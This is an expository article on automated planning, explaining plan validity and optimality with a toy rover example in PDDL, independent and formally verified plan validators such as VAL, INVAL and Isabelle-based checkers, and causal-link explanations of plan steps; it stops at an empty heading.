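# Plan validation, plan explanation and the inspectability of symbolic plans

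## What a symbolic plan is and what it means for one to be correct

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a course of action in advance. A symbolic planner is a program that takes a written description of a situation, the available actions and the desired outcome, and returns an explicit list of actions that leads to that outcome. Researchers have built planners for logistics, plant control, observation scheduling, spacecraft and planetary rovers. The usual style of description dates from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note from SRI, a research institute in California.

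A person can read such a list, and a second program can step through it, before it is executed. This makes symbolic plans unusually open to inspection. But the value of an inspection depends on what the inspector means by "correct", which has at least four meanings here.

### States, actions and plans

A planner works with facts, which are statements such as "the rover is at the base" that are either true or false at any moment. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and a fact missing from the set counts as false.

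Actions lead from one state to another. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all the preconditions of *a*. Carrying it out then produces the state

*s′* = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is *s* without the facts that *a* makes false and with the facts that *a* makes true. Every other fact stays as it was. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use this form and give each action a positive cost as well, which can stand for energy, time or money.

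The domain model is a written description of the available actions, with the preconditions and effects of each. A planning task consists of a domain model, particular objects, an initial state and a goal. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. It usually leaves much of the state unspecified, and any state that contains the goal facts satisfies it.

In a toy example small enough to work by hand, a rover starts at its base and must collect a sample from a crater. A ridge lies between the base and the crater, off the direct route. The rover can take a sample only if its arm is warm, and the arm starts cold. Sunlight will warm the arm, but only the ridge is sunlit. The rover's lamp could warm the arm anywhere, but it is broken.

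| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive from *x* to *y* | rover at *x* | rover at *y* | rover at *x* | base–ridge 2, ridge–crater 2, base–crater 3, in either direction |
| warm-arm | rover at a sunlit place | arm warm | nothing | 1 |
| lamp-warm | lamp works | arm warm | nothing | 1 |
| sample | rover at the crater, arm warm | sample taken | nothing | 1 |

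The initial state contains "rover at base" and "ridge sunlit" but not "lamp works". No action makes "lamp works" true, so lamp-warm is never applicable. The goal is the single fact "sample taken". From the base, the rover can reach only nine states: it can be in any of three places with a cold arm, a warm arm, or a warm arm and a sample.

### Writing the task down in PDDL

Planners need such a description in a notation that a program can read. The standard one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott of Yale released in 1998. Its manual, *PDDL* (1998), presents it as the problem-specification language for that year's planning competition. Here is warm-arm in PDDL:

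```
(:action warm-arm
  :parameters   (?p - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?p) (sunlit ?p))
  :effect       (and (arm-warm)
                     (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

The symbol `?p` is a variable. A planner replaces it with each place in turn, producing three concrete actions: warm-arm at the base, at the ridge and at the crater. Only the one at the ridge can ever apply. The last line adds 1 to a running total, and the task can include an instruction to minimise that total. Under the cost rules of the 2008 planning competition (IPC-2008), no action can lower the total, so a planner cannot reduce it by adding steps. The drive action is similar, except that its effects include `(not (at ?from))`, which is how PDDL makes a fact false.

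A PDDL task is written in two files. One contains the domain model, and the other contains the objects, the initial state and the goal, so the same domain model can be used for any number of tasks. McDermott's maxim for the language was "physics, not advice", which Fox and Long, in *PDDL2.1*, interpret to mean that a description should express how the world behaves, not how a planner should search. This also helps with checking, because a description without advice to one planner is equally usable by another planner, a checking program or a person working by hand.

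### Valid plans and optimal plans

A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩. It is valid for a planning task if there are states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ such that

- *s*₀ is the initial state;
- for every step *i*, the preconditions of *a*ᵢ are all in *s*ᵢ₋₁, and *s*ᵢ is the state that *a*ᵢ produces from *s*ᵢ₋₁;
- *s*ₙ contains every goal fact.

Fox and Long distinguish executable plans from valid ones. A plan is executable if each action is applicable when its turn comes, and valid if it is executable and also ends in a state that satisfies the goal. In the toy rover example, "drive from base to crater, sample" is not executable, because the arm is still cold at the second step. "Drive from base to ridge, warm-arm" is executable but not valid, because the rover ends up without a sample.

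The following plan is valid: drive from base to ridge, warm-arm, drive from ridge to crater, sample. The first drive is applicable because the rover is at the base. The rover is then at the ridge, which is sunlit, so warm-arm is applicable. The second drive takes the rover to the crater and does not change "arm warm", so both preconditions of sample are true, and sample produces the goal fact. The plan costs 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6.

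An optimal plan is a valid plan of least total cost. The plan just given is optimal, but showing this requires reasoning about every valid plan, whereas showing that it is valid requires checking only the plan itself. Any valid plan must include sample (cost 1). Sampling needs a warm arm, and the lamp cannot be used, so the plan must also include warm-arm (cost 1) at the ridge. The rover must therefore travel from the base to the ridge and then from the ridge to the crater, and each of these journeys costs at least 2. No valid plan can cost less than 6. Driving straight to the crater, going back to the ridge to warm the arm and then returning to the crater is also a valid plan, but it costs 9.

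Checking that a plan is valid only requires stepping through that plan, but proving it optimal requires showing that no other possible plan is better.

### Four questions about correctness

Both definitions refer only to the planning task, not to an actual rover, its operators or what they want. An assurance that a plan "is correct" may not cover any of these. Four questions therefore need separate answers.

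*Is the plan valid in the model?* A program can answer this question yes or no by applying the definition above.

*Is the model true of the world?* In the toy rover's domain model, the arm stays warm on the drive from the ridge to the crater only because drive has no effect on "arm warm". A real arm might be cold again on arrival, and the plan would then fail even though it is valid. Fox and Long remark that a planner works with "models of the world and not the physical world itself", and their own paper contains an example of a modelling error. In its example task, a truck has to get from Rome to Paris, but the line that should declare the road has "acessible" for "accessible". Read literally, the task gives the truck no direct road and too little fuel to go round by Berlin, so it has no valid plan. Errors in the model can also make a checking program reject a plan that would work. If someone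 has repaired the lamp but nobody has updated the initial state, "drive from base to crater, lamp-warm, sample" would work at a cost of 5, but the program would reject it. Simulation inside the model cannot expose either kind of error as long as the plan and the check rest on the same false description. Finding such errors requires observing the world or having someone who knows the machinery review the model.

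*Does a person understand the plan?* An operator who has not heard about the lamp will see the rover set off for the ridge and wonder why it is going the long way round. The plan is valid and optimal, but it looks like a mistake to her. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) traces the need for explanations to two sources. People are much less able than a planner to work through alternatives, and they may judge the plan by a different model of the task, as this operator does. In the first case the person needs help with the reasoning, and in the second she needs her beliefs corrected. An explanation that supplies the wrong kind of help is not much use. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore use separate notation for the model the robot plans with and the model a human observer attributes to the robot.

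*Is the goal what people want?* The optimal plan ends with the rover in the crater. If its operators assumed it would return to base, the result is wrong even though the plan is valid, and even if the model is accurate and everyone understands each step. Adding "rover at base" to the goal raises the least cost from 6 to 9. This mismatch arises easily because a goal is only a partial description. *Goal Alignment* (2023), which treats matching an AI system's aims to human values as a planning problem, uses the same definition, under which every state that contains the goal facts counts as success. The planner can therefore fill in whatever the goal leaves out in the way that minimizes the plan's cost.

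Almost any combination of answers is possible. A plan can be easy to follow but invalid, or valid but pointless. Of the four questions, validity is the only one that a program can decide from the written task alone.

### Why an explicit plan invites checking

One reason is that the whole plan exists before the first action. If the rover's operators discover before it sets out that the arm will be cold at the crater, they lose a few minutes instead of wasting the drive. A system that chooses each action only when it is due may behave just as well, but its operators have no complete plan to check beforehand.

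A PDDL plan also has a defined meaning, provided that everyone reads PDDL the same way. Its reader doesn't have to guess where and how to act, as they would with an instruction like "warm up the arm and fetch a sample". Fox and Long recount that the 1998 version of PDDL had a syntax but no formal semantics, and relied on an understanding of actions that most planning researchers already shared. That understanding was enough for simple actions but not for numeric quantities. Fox and Long then supplied formal definitions, including what makes a plan valid, for a version of the language with numbers and with actions that take time. With such definitions, two people or programs that check the same plan against the same task should reach the same verdict, and if they disagree, at least one of them has made an error that can be found.

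Checking a plan is usually far easier than finding one. A checker goes through the plan once, comparing each action's preconditions with the current state and then updating the state. The work grows in proportion to the length of the plan and the size of its actions. A planner has to search among states whose number can double with every added fact, so a task with 100 facts may have about 10³⁰ states. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a task has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, conclude that no polynomial-time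 algorithm can handle all planning tasks unless P = PSPACE, which nobody has proved or ruled out.

The comparison needs two qualifications. First, checking a plan takes little computation relative to the plan's length, but not always relative to the size of the task. Bylander notes that the length of a solution may be exponential in the size of the task. If twenty facts serve as the digits of a binary counter and the goal is to count from all zeros to all ones, the plan has 1,048,575 steps, and a checker has to go through every one. Second, proving that a plan is optimal may take as much computation as finding it did. To confirm that a plan of cost 6 is optimal, a checker must rule out every plan of cost 5 or less, and Helmert and Röger show that deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost bound is also PSPACE-complete. In general, there is no proof of manageable size like the short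 argument that worked for the toy rover.

Whether a plan is valid depends only on the plan and the task, not on where the plan came from. This has become more important as language models have learned to plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave 360 new PDDL tasks to several language models and conventional planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best conventional planner solved 234, and one plan from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps. Language models do not guarantee valid plans, so Corrêa et al. checked every plan with VAL, a standard validation program, and discarded those that failed.

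People use this openness to inspection in three main ways. In validation, a program separate from the planner decides whether a plan is valid for its task. The organisers of the 2002 planning competition had about 5,000 plans to judge, too many to check by hand. In explanation, a person's question, such as why the rover goes by the ridge, is answered from the plan and the domain model. In human review, people with the authority to change or reject the plan examine it. They may know things about the rover, or about what its operators want, that nobody wrote into the task.

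## Checking a plan with an independent validator

A validator, the program that decides whether a plan is valid, reads the same two PDDL files as the planner, plus the plan itself. Because it does no searching, it can be much shorter than a planner. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) gives this simplicity as the main reason to trust a validator, since people can inspect it more easily than the planner that produced the plan. Validators for richer kinds of plan lose much of that simplicity, and researchers have found the most widely used one accepting invalid plans.

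### Stepping through a classical plan

In classical planning, actions are instantaneous and happen one at a time. A validator for such plans works as follows.

1. Read the domain model, the rest of the task and the plan. Check that every name has a declaration and that every object has the right type for the place where it appears.
2. Set the current state *s* to the initial state.
3. Take the next action in the plan, find its description in the domain model and replace the variables with the plan's objects.
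4. Check each precondition against *s*. A fact that the action needs must be in *s*, and a fact that it forbids must be absent. If a precondition fails, reject the plan and report the step.
5. Replace *s* with (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no actions are left. Accept the plan if *s* now satisfies the goal, and reject it otherwise.

The order of operations in step 5 matters. If a plan included a drive from the crater to the crater, the action would both remove and add "rover at crater". Removing the fact first leaves the toy rover in the crater, while adding it first would leave the rover with no location.

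Here is the procedure applied to a bad plan for the toy rover: drive from base to crater, warm-arm, sample.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive from base to crater | rover at base: true | rover now at crater |
| 2 | warm-arm at the crater | rover at crater: true; crater sunlit: false | plan rejected |
| 3 | sample | not checked | |

If a checker had ignored the failure and applied the effects of warm-arm anyway, the arm would have become warm, the sample action would have passed, and the final state would have contained "sample taken". A validator therefore has to check every step, not just the final state. The states after the first failure are meaningless, so the first error is the one to fix.

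Besides needing only one pass through the plan, a validator avoids much of the preparation that many planners do. Planners often begin by replacing the variables in every action with every possible combination of objects, and in a large task this step alone can be infeasible. A validator only has to replace the variables in the plan's own actions, using the objects the plan names.

### Why hierarchical plans are harder to check

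Some planning tasks restrict how a plan may reach its goal. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the domain model also contains compound tasks, such as "fetch a sample", and methods, which specify how to break a compound task into smaller ones. A plan is a solution only if it is executable and can be derived from the initial compound task by applying methods until only actions remain. Suppose the only method for "fetch a sample" is to drive to the ridge, warm the arm, drive to the crater and sample. The plan of cost 9 that visits the crater first would obtain the sample, but an HTN validator must reject it because the method cannot produce it.

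The validator receives only the actions and must find a derivation for them. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that this problem is NP-complete. A derivation is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-complete even if the action sequence is known to be executable, and even if no action has preconditions or effects.

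In the proof by Behnke and colleagues, the difficulty comes from deciding which compound task each action came from when many of the actions are identical. The proof starts from the known hard problem of choosing *k* towns on a map so that every road has a chosen town at one end at least. It turns the map into an HTN task with one action per town and one compound task per road, which a method can replace with the action for either of the road's two towns. The plan to be checked contains each town's action as many times as there are roads. For every town that has to be left out, another compound task uses up all the copies of one town's action, so that no road can use that town. Filler tasks account for the remaining copies. A derivation exists exactly when *k* towns are enough.

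The check is easier if every method puts its steps in a fixed order, because it then amounts to parsing a sentence with a context-free grammar, which takes polynomial time. A planner can also make the check easier by outputting its derivation. This should include both the methods it applied and which action came from which compound task. Behnke and colleagues proved that, given only the list of methods, matching their outcome to a partially ordered plan is also NP-complete.

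These results assume that the variables in the methods have already been replaced with objects. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, studied the check on descriptions that still contain variables, which is how people write them. For these descriptions the check is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can handle the general case. If every method produces at least one task, the complexity drops to PSPACE-complete. That condition holds in 11 of the 24 totally ordered domains of the 2023 planning competition and in 8 of the 11 partially ordered ones.

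### VAL and its reports

The standard validator for PDDL is VAL, which grew out of the 2002 planning competition. Drew McDermott had already written a simple PDDL validator, but it accepted only plans that run one action after another and could not check the actions with durations that the competition introduced. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, write that the competition's formal definition of the language made an automatic validator possible.

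VAL also helped people understand that definition. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) remark that few people read a formal semantics in detail and even fewer understand all of it. Competitors could instead run small plans through VAL and see which it rejected. This helped even developers who had proved their planners sound, since such a proof relies on the developers' own reading of the language.

Run without options, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A verbose mode lists the actions that failed, and a further option gives advice on each unsatisfied condition. VAL builds this advice from the structure of the condition:

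- For a fact with the wrong truth value, the advice is to make it true or false.
- For a failed numeric comparison, the advice is to satisfy it, and VAL prints the current values.
- For conditions joined by "and", VAL lists the unsatisfied ones, all of which need attention.
- For conditions joined by "or", it lists the alternatives, of which at least one must become true.

For the bad rover plan, these rules produce a single piece of advice, which is to make "crater sunlit" true. They leave out "rover at crater", which already holds. The advice is accurate but of limited help, because no action can light the crater. The remedy is to warm the arm somewhere else, and a person has to work that out. In general, VAL's advice identifies what must become true, but not the actions that might achieve it or the problems those actions might cause elsewhere in the plan. Howey and colleagues were adding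 automatic repairs for simple cases, such as a missing fact that only one action can supply.

VAL can also produce a typeset report with a step-by-step account of the check, a chart of when each action runs, and graphs of any numeric quantities. For example, if a plan makes a fuel tank overflow, a graph of the fuel level can show the planner's user a better time to refuel.

### Plans with durations

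Real drives take time, and a rover may do two things at once. In PDDL2.1, the modeller marks each condition of a timed action according to when it must hold: at the start, at the end, or throughout. Each effect happens at either the start or the end. Here is a timed version of warm-arm:

```
(:durative-action warm-arm
  :parameters (?p - place)
  :duration   (= ?duration 1)
  :condition  (and (at start (at ?p))
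                   (over all (at ?p))
                   (over all (sunlit ?p)))
  :effect     (at end (arm-warm)))
```

Suppose that a drive removes the rover from its old position at the start and puts it in the new one at the end. Sampling needs a warm arm at the start, and needs the rover in the crater both at the start and throughout. It produces the sample at the end. Each action takes as many minutes as it used to cost. A plan now lists starting times on the left and durations in brackets:

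```
1.00: (drive base ridge)    [2.00]
3.01: (warm-arm ridge)      [1.00]
4.01: (drive ridge crater)  [2.00]
6.02: (sample)              [1.00]
```

Fox and Long check a plan whose actions take time by converting it into a plan of instantaneous events. Each action becomes a start event and an end event, and events that share a time form a "happening". Between each pair of successive happenings during an action, the validator inserts a test of the conditions that must hold throughout that action. One test per gap is enough because facts change only at happenings. The validator then steps through the events in order, much as it would with a classical plan.

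| Time | Event | Check and result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | first drive starts | rover at base: true; rover leaves base |
| 3.00 | first drive ends | rover at ridge |
| 3.01 | warm-arm starts | rover at ridge: true |
| 3.51 | test for warm-arm | rover at ridge, ridge sunlit: both true |
| 4.01 | warm-arm ends, second drive starts | rover at ridge: true; arm warm, rover leaves ridge |
| 6.01 | second drive ends | rover at crater |
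| 6.02 | sample starts | rover at crater, arm warm: both true |
| 6.52 | test for sample | rover at crater: true |
| 7.02 | sample ends | sample taken, goal satisfied |

If the second drive starts at 3.51, halfway through the warming, every condition at the start or end of an action still holds. But the start of the drive is now a happening in the middle of warm-arm, so the validator tests twice, at 3.26 and at 3.76, whether the conditions required throughout warm-arm hold. The second test fails because the rover has left the ridge, and the validator rejects the plan.

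At 4.01 two events coincide, which is allowed only if they do not interfere. Abdulaziz and Koller state the rule for two events *a* and *b* in terms of the facts that each one mentions in its preconditions, adds and deletes:

pre(*a*) ∩ (add(*b*) ∪ del(*b*)) = ∅ and add(*a*) ∩ del(*b*) = ∅,

and the same with *a* and *b* exchanged. The end of warm-arm only adds "arm warm", while the start of the drive only needs and deletes "rover at ridge", so the two are compatible. The end of the first drive, however, adds "rover at ridge", which the start of warm-arm needs. That is why warm-arm starts at 3.01 and not at 3.00.

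The rule is deliberately conservative. If an action needs *p* or *q*, it may not start at the instant when another action deletes *p*, even if *q* is true the whole time. Fox and Long accept this because the alternative would seem to require trying every order of the simultaneous events, while their rule takes polynomial time to apply. Two simultaneous events may both increase or decrease the same quantity, since the order makes no difference, but one event may not read a quantity while the other changes it.

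Conditions that must hold throughout an action do not apply at its two end points, so the rover may leave the ridge at the instant the warming finishes. If the modeller had also required "rover at ridge" at the end of warm-arm, the drive would have had to start slightly later.

If an action has an effect at its end only when some condition held at its start, the validator cannot tell from the state at the end whether to apply the effect, so it must keep extra information. Fox and Long record whether the condition held by adding a private fact to the state at the start, which no other action can access or change, and checking it at the end. They do not allow an effect at the start to depend on a condition at the end, because a later condition would then change an earlier state.

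### Tolerance and continuous change

The plan above leaves a gap of 0.01 minutes before the arm starts warming. In theory any gap greater than zero would be enough, but planners write times as decimals of limited length, and programs calculate with rounded numbers. If a task required an action at exactly √2 minutes, no finite decimal would be exact, so a strict validator would reject every written plan. Fox and Long therefore check numeric conditions to within a tolerance, and use the same value as the minimum gap between conflicting events.

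The user has to set this tolerance when running VAL. The rover's plan passes with a tolerance of 0.001 but fails with 0.1, because its gaps are then too short. Abdulaziz and Koller avoid the setting by calculating with exact fractions and accepting any gap above zero. This removes an arbitrary choice from the definition of a valid plan, but it also accepts plans that rely on a gap of a billionth of a second, which no rover could execute. People who use the exact definition should check separately that the gaps are realistic.

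VAL can also check quantities that change while an action runs, such as the charge in a battery. The domain model gives the rate of change. If several actions affect the same quantity, VAL adds their contributions and solves the resulting differential equations for each interval between happenings.

A single test in each interval is no longer enough. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition that requires *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for all times between 0 and 3. The left-hand side is 1 at the beginning and 73 at the end, but −1 at *t* = 1. The validator therefore has to check whether the expression has any roots in the interval. If a condition contains an "or", the validator has to find when each alternative holds and check that together these times cover the whole interval.

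How well a validator can check continuous change depends on the equations. If no quantity affects its own rate of change, even indirectly, and no rate involves division by a changing quantity, every quantity is a polynomial in time. For example, the speed of a car with constant acceleration is linear in time and its distance is quadratic. Where quantities do affect their own rates, exponential and trigonometric functions can appear. According to Howey and Long, VAL in 2003 could guarantee an answer only if all continuous effects were linear, or if they were polynomial and no condition that had to hold throughout an interval involved a degree above two. A year later it handled polynomials generally and some exponential functions. Howey and colleagues needed the exponential functions to model the battery of Beagle 2, a Mars lander, and solved some of the equations numerically. Numerical solutions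 are approximate, so a verdict that a battery stays just above its minimum charge deserves less confidence than a verdict on whether a true-or-false fact holds.

### Bugs in the validators

VAL finds roots and solves differential equations, so it is no longer a short program that anyone can read through. It is also written in C++ with many optimisations for speed, which makes it harder to compare with the definitions it should implement. One remedy is a second validator by a different author. Patrik Haslum wrote *INVAL*, the Independent PDDL plan Validator, in Common Lisp, as a simple implementation of the published definitions to complement VAL. It handles numbers but not durations, and it is slow.

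In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018), Abdulaziz and Lammich compared VAL and INVAL with a third validator that they had built. They used the Fast Downward planner to generate plans for tasks from 27 domains of past planning competitions. INVAL accepted 1,374 of these plans. VAL accepted 1,263 and crashed on the other 111, all in seven of the domains.

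A crash at least draws attention to itself. Outside the competition tasks, Abdulaziz and Lammich found errors of other kinds:

- VAL could mistake one fact for another. If an action needed the fact `(P OA OB)`, VAL would accept `(P O AOB)` in its place. This enabled them to construct incorrect plans that VAL reported as valid.
- VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan because it contained an action with no preconditions.
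- INVAL never finished if the domain model declared types in a circle and its type-checker was on.

The first bug is the most serious because it lets VAL accept invalid plans. The two facts become identical if the spaces are removed, which suggests that VAL was comparing names that it had run together. If so, in a rover task with sites called A, B, AB and BB, VAL could treat a road from A to BB as a road from AB to B, and accept a drive along a road that does not exist.

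Abdulaziz and Lammich reported all the bugs to the two projects. Anyone who depends on a particular copy of VAL can test it with the example above in a few minutes. But the false acceptance had not shown up on any of the competition tasks, and Abdulaziz and Lammich take this as a reason not to rely on testing alone.

### Validators with a proof of correctness

Their own validator comes with a mathematical proof that it gives the right answer. They wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover, where a person supplies the main steps of a proof and the computer fills in the details. Every theorem has to pass through a small central part of Isabelle, the kernel, so a bug elsewhere can cause a proof to fail but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

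Abdulaziz and Lammich began with a specification, a definition of a valid plan written for clarity and not for speed. It requires that there be a state *M*′ such that the plan leads from the initial state to *M*′, and *M*′ satisfies the goal. A computer cannot run this definition directly, since it uses abstract sets and the phrase "there is". They therefore replaced its parts, one at a time, with algorithms and data structures, and proved at each stage that the answer stayed the same. For example, a search through the type hierarchy replaced the abstract definition of a subtype, and balanced trees replaced sets. Isabelle then generated a program in the language Standard ML from the result. The final theorem is

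check_plan(*P*, *π*) succeeds ⇔ *P* is well formed and *π* is valid for *P*,

where *P* is the planning task and *π* the plan. Read from left to right, it excludes the acceptance of a wrong plan. Read from right to left, it excludes the rejection of a valid plan for a well-formed task. VAL had made both kinds of mistake.

The advantage for a human reviewer is that only the specification needs reading. Abdulaziz and Lammich counted the lines of code that define the same notions in each validator:

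| Definition | VAL | INVAL | Isabelle/HOL specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying an action | 75 | 23 | 3 |
| Action is applicable | 67 | 69 | 15 |
| Action has suitable arguments | 87 | 77 | 25 |
| Plan is valid | 224 | 163 | 50 |

They call the comparison only indicative because the three programs support different features. The verified program that runs is also longer than its specification, but the proof removes the need to read the program's code.

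Formally verified programs are often slower than unverified ones. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than its unverified counterpart. Their own validator slows down much less, and in many domains it was about as fast as VAL. In the visitall domain, its slowest check took about two and a half times as long as VAL's slowest, while INVAL's slowest took almost forty times as long as theirs.

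Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020) later published the Isabelle definitions in *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, along with verified checkers for both PDDL and the format that Fast Downward uses internally. Abdulaziz and Koller then built a verified validator for plans whose actions have durations. They found Fox and Long's definition of validity too close to an algorithm to be easily readable, so they wrote a more abstract one and proved that their program implements it. On plans for the temporal domains of the 2014 competition, their validator and VAL agreed on every plan. Theirs was consistently slower but never took more than a second. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends verified checking to claims that a temporal task has no plan.

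### What still has to be trusted

The theorem guarantees that the program matches the specification, but the specification might be wrong. A temporal specification could, through a small slip, test the conditions for warm-arm just before each happening strictly between the action's start and end, but not just before the end itself. In the impatient operator's plan, the only such test would come just before 3.51, when the rover is still at the ridge. The validator would therefore wrongly accept the plan, even if the proof were correct.

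Abdulaziz and Lammich reduce this risk by proving further theorems about the specification. For example, they prove that a well-typed plan can never lead to a state that contains undeclared facts or objects of the wrong type, and that their definition agrees with an earlier account of STRIPS by Vladimir Lifschitz. Such theorems make a mistake less likely to go unnoticed, but people still have to judge whether the theorems are the right ones.

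The parser, which turns the PDDL text into the form that the proof covers, is not itself verified. If it dropped a precondition, the verified part would give a correct answer about the wrong task. The code that reads the command line and prints the verdict is unverified too. Users also rely on Isabelle's kernel, its code generator and the Standard ML compiler. These are general-purpose tools, so mistakes in them have more chances to be noticed than mistakes in a program that only planning researchers use.

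The verdict applies only to the files the validator received. If someone corrected the domain model after the planner had read it, or edited the plan after validation, the verdict may not apply to the plan the rover carries out. Keeping the exact files with the verdict avoids this. The check for declared names will catch some spelling mistakes, but not an effect the modeller forgot. Finding a missing effect requires checks on the domain model itself.

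### Choosing validators and reading a disagreement

The contents of the domain model largely determine which validator is suitable.

| The domain model contains | Suitable validator | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| facts, types and action costs, no durations | verified validator of Abdulaziz and Lammich | the theorem does not cover the plan's total cost |
| numeric quantities, no durations | VAL and INVAL | neither has a proof |
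| durations, no numeric quantities | verified validator of Abdulaziz and Koller | accepts unrealistically small gaps |
| durations with numeric quantities or continuous change | VAL | no proof, and the tolerance affects the verdict |
| compound tasks and methods | an HTN validator | some checks may take very long |

A verified validator is the natural first choice when it covers the whole model, especially for plans from a source that doesn't guarantee validity, such as a language model. Otherwise, it makes sense to run two validators if a wrong plan would have serious consequences, since the extra time is usually small. Haslum writes in *INVAL*'s documentation that agreement between the two is a reason for greater confidence, while disagreement points to a flaw in one of them or an ambiguity in the planning language. Agreement is weaker evidence against errors in the input, since both programs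 read the same files.

When two validators appear to disagree, the first thing to check is whether both returned a verdict. A crash, a timeout or an unsupported feature is not a verdict. A script that treats every result other than "valid" as "invalid" would have discarded 111 good plans in Abdulaziz and Lammich's experiment. For timed plans, the next thing to check is the tolerance.

If both verdicts are genuine, the validator that rejected the plan usually identifies a step and a precondition. A person can then work out the state before that step by hand and check the fact in question. They can also quickly test for the confusion of facts that affected VAL by giving the objects very different names and running both validators again.

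Sometimes two validators disagree even though neither has a bug. One competition task contained a type with an empty list of objects. VAL and INVAL accepted it, while the verified validator rejected it, in keeping with the published grammar. A plan whose first action starts at time 0 could also cause disagreement, because Fox and Long's definition excludes it but Abdulaziz and Koller's allows it. PDDL also lets a modeller declare that a type belongs to "either" of two larger types, and validators differ on what this means. The best response is to rewrite the model or the plan so that it has only one reading, for instance by starting the first action at 0.01, and then to run both validators again. Nobody should treat the plan as validated until the validators agree or someone has traced the difference to a bug in one of them.

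## Explaining what each step of a plan is for

A validator can confirm that the toy rover's plan works without showing the operator why the rover heads for the ridge. People often want to know why a plan includes a particular action. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions. The largest group, 75 questions, were about why the plan used a particular action. The standard answer traces how the action's effects contribute to later actions and, through them, to the goal.

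### Recovering the causal links

A causal link is a record that one action produces a fact that a later action or the goal needs. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) writes it as a triple of producer, fact and consumer. The idea comes from partial-order planning, in which a planner fixes the order of two steps only if it has a reason to, and stores causal links as it builds the plan. Planners that search forward from the initial state usually do not store them, but a program can recover them from the finished plan. Kambhampati and Kedar (1991) give a procedure for this, which is simplest when the plan is a plain sequence:

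1. Add a "start" step that produces every fact in the initial state, and a "finish" step that has the goal facts as its preconditions.
2. Take a step and one of its preconditions.
3. Search backwards from that step for the nearest one that makes the precondition true. If a step that makes it false turns up first, the plan is invalid.
4. Record a link between the two steps.
5. Repeat until every precondition of every step has a link.

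The rover's plan has seven links.

| Step that needs the fact | Fact | Step that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| drive from base to ridge | rover at base | start |
| warm-arm | rover at ridge | drive from base to ridge |
| warm-arm | ridge sunlit | start |
| drive from ridge to crater | rover at ridge | drive from base to ridge |
| sample | rover at crater | drive from ridge to crater |
| sample | arm warm | warm-arm |
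| finish | sample taken | sample |

To explain a step, the program follows the links forward from it until it reaches the goal. Two chains lead from the drive to the ridge:

```
                 rover at ridge                    arm warm
               ┌────────────────► warm-arm ─────────────────────────┐
drive to ridge ┤                                                    ├► sample ──► goal
               └────────────────► drive to crater ──────────────────┘
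                 rover at ridge                    rover at crater
```

The upper chain is the answer the operator wants. The rover goes to the ridge to warm its arm because it needs a warm arm to take the sample. The lower chain is equally correct but useless to her, since it amounts to saying that the rover drives to the ridge so that it can drive away again. Even the upper chain leaves out why the arm has to warm up at the ridge in particular. A good explanation adds that reason, "ridge sunlit", which is a side link from the start step.

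If the plan leaves some steps unordered, the program must also check that no step that could fall between the producer and the consumer would undo the fact. Kambhampati and Kedar show that the work then grows with the cube of the number of steps, if the number of preconditions and effects per action is bounded. This still takes little computation compared with planning.

A link can also connect steps that are far apart. *Explainable Planning* (2017) describes a plan for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the equipment within its thermal limits during peak demand in the evening. A person reading the plan from top to bottom could easily miss the connection.

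### Records first kept for repairing plans

Planners used records of this kind internally long before anyone turned them into explanations for users. *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (Kambhampati and Hendler, 1992) traces them back to STRIPS, which stored a "triangle table" of the dependencies between its actions and the state of the world. In a film from SRI, the founder of its AI laboratory moves the boxes that the robot Shakey is working with, and the program monitoring the robot uses the stored information to recover and complete the plan.

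Kambhampati and Hendler call the full set of links a validation structure, and treat it as an explanation of why the plan is correct. Their program PRIAR used it to adapt an old plan to a changed task, by looking for three kinds of defect. In the rover's case:

- If the operators add "rover at base" to the goal, the plan has a missing link, because no step brings the rover back.
- If a cloud covers the ridge, the link for "ridge sunlit" fails, and warm-arm can no longer go ahead.
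- If the operators want only a warm arm and no sample, the links that lead to the sample become unnecessary, and so do the last two steps.

A human reviewer can use the same record to see which parts of the initial state the plan relies on. Here, the links from the start step show only "rover at base" and "ridge sunlit". The plan does not depend on whether the lamp works, so a reviewer with little time should check the sunlight first.

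### Proofs for hierarchical plans

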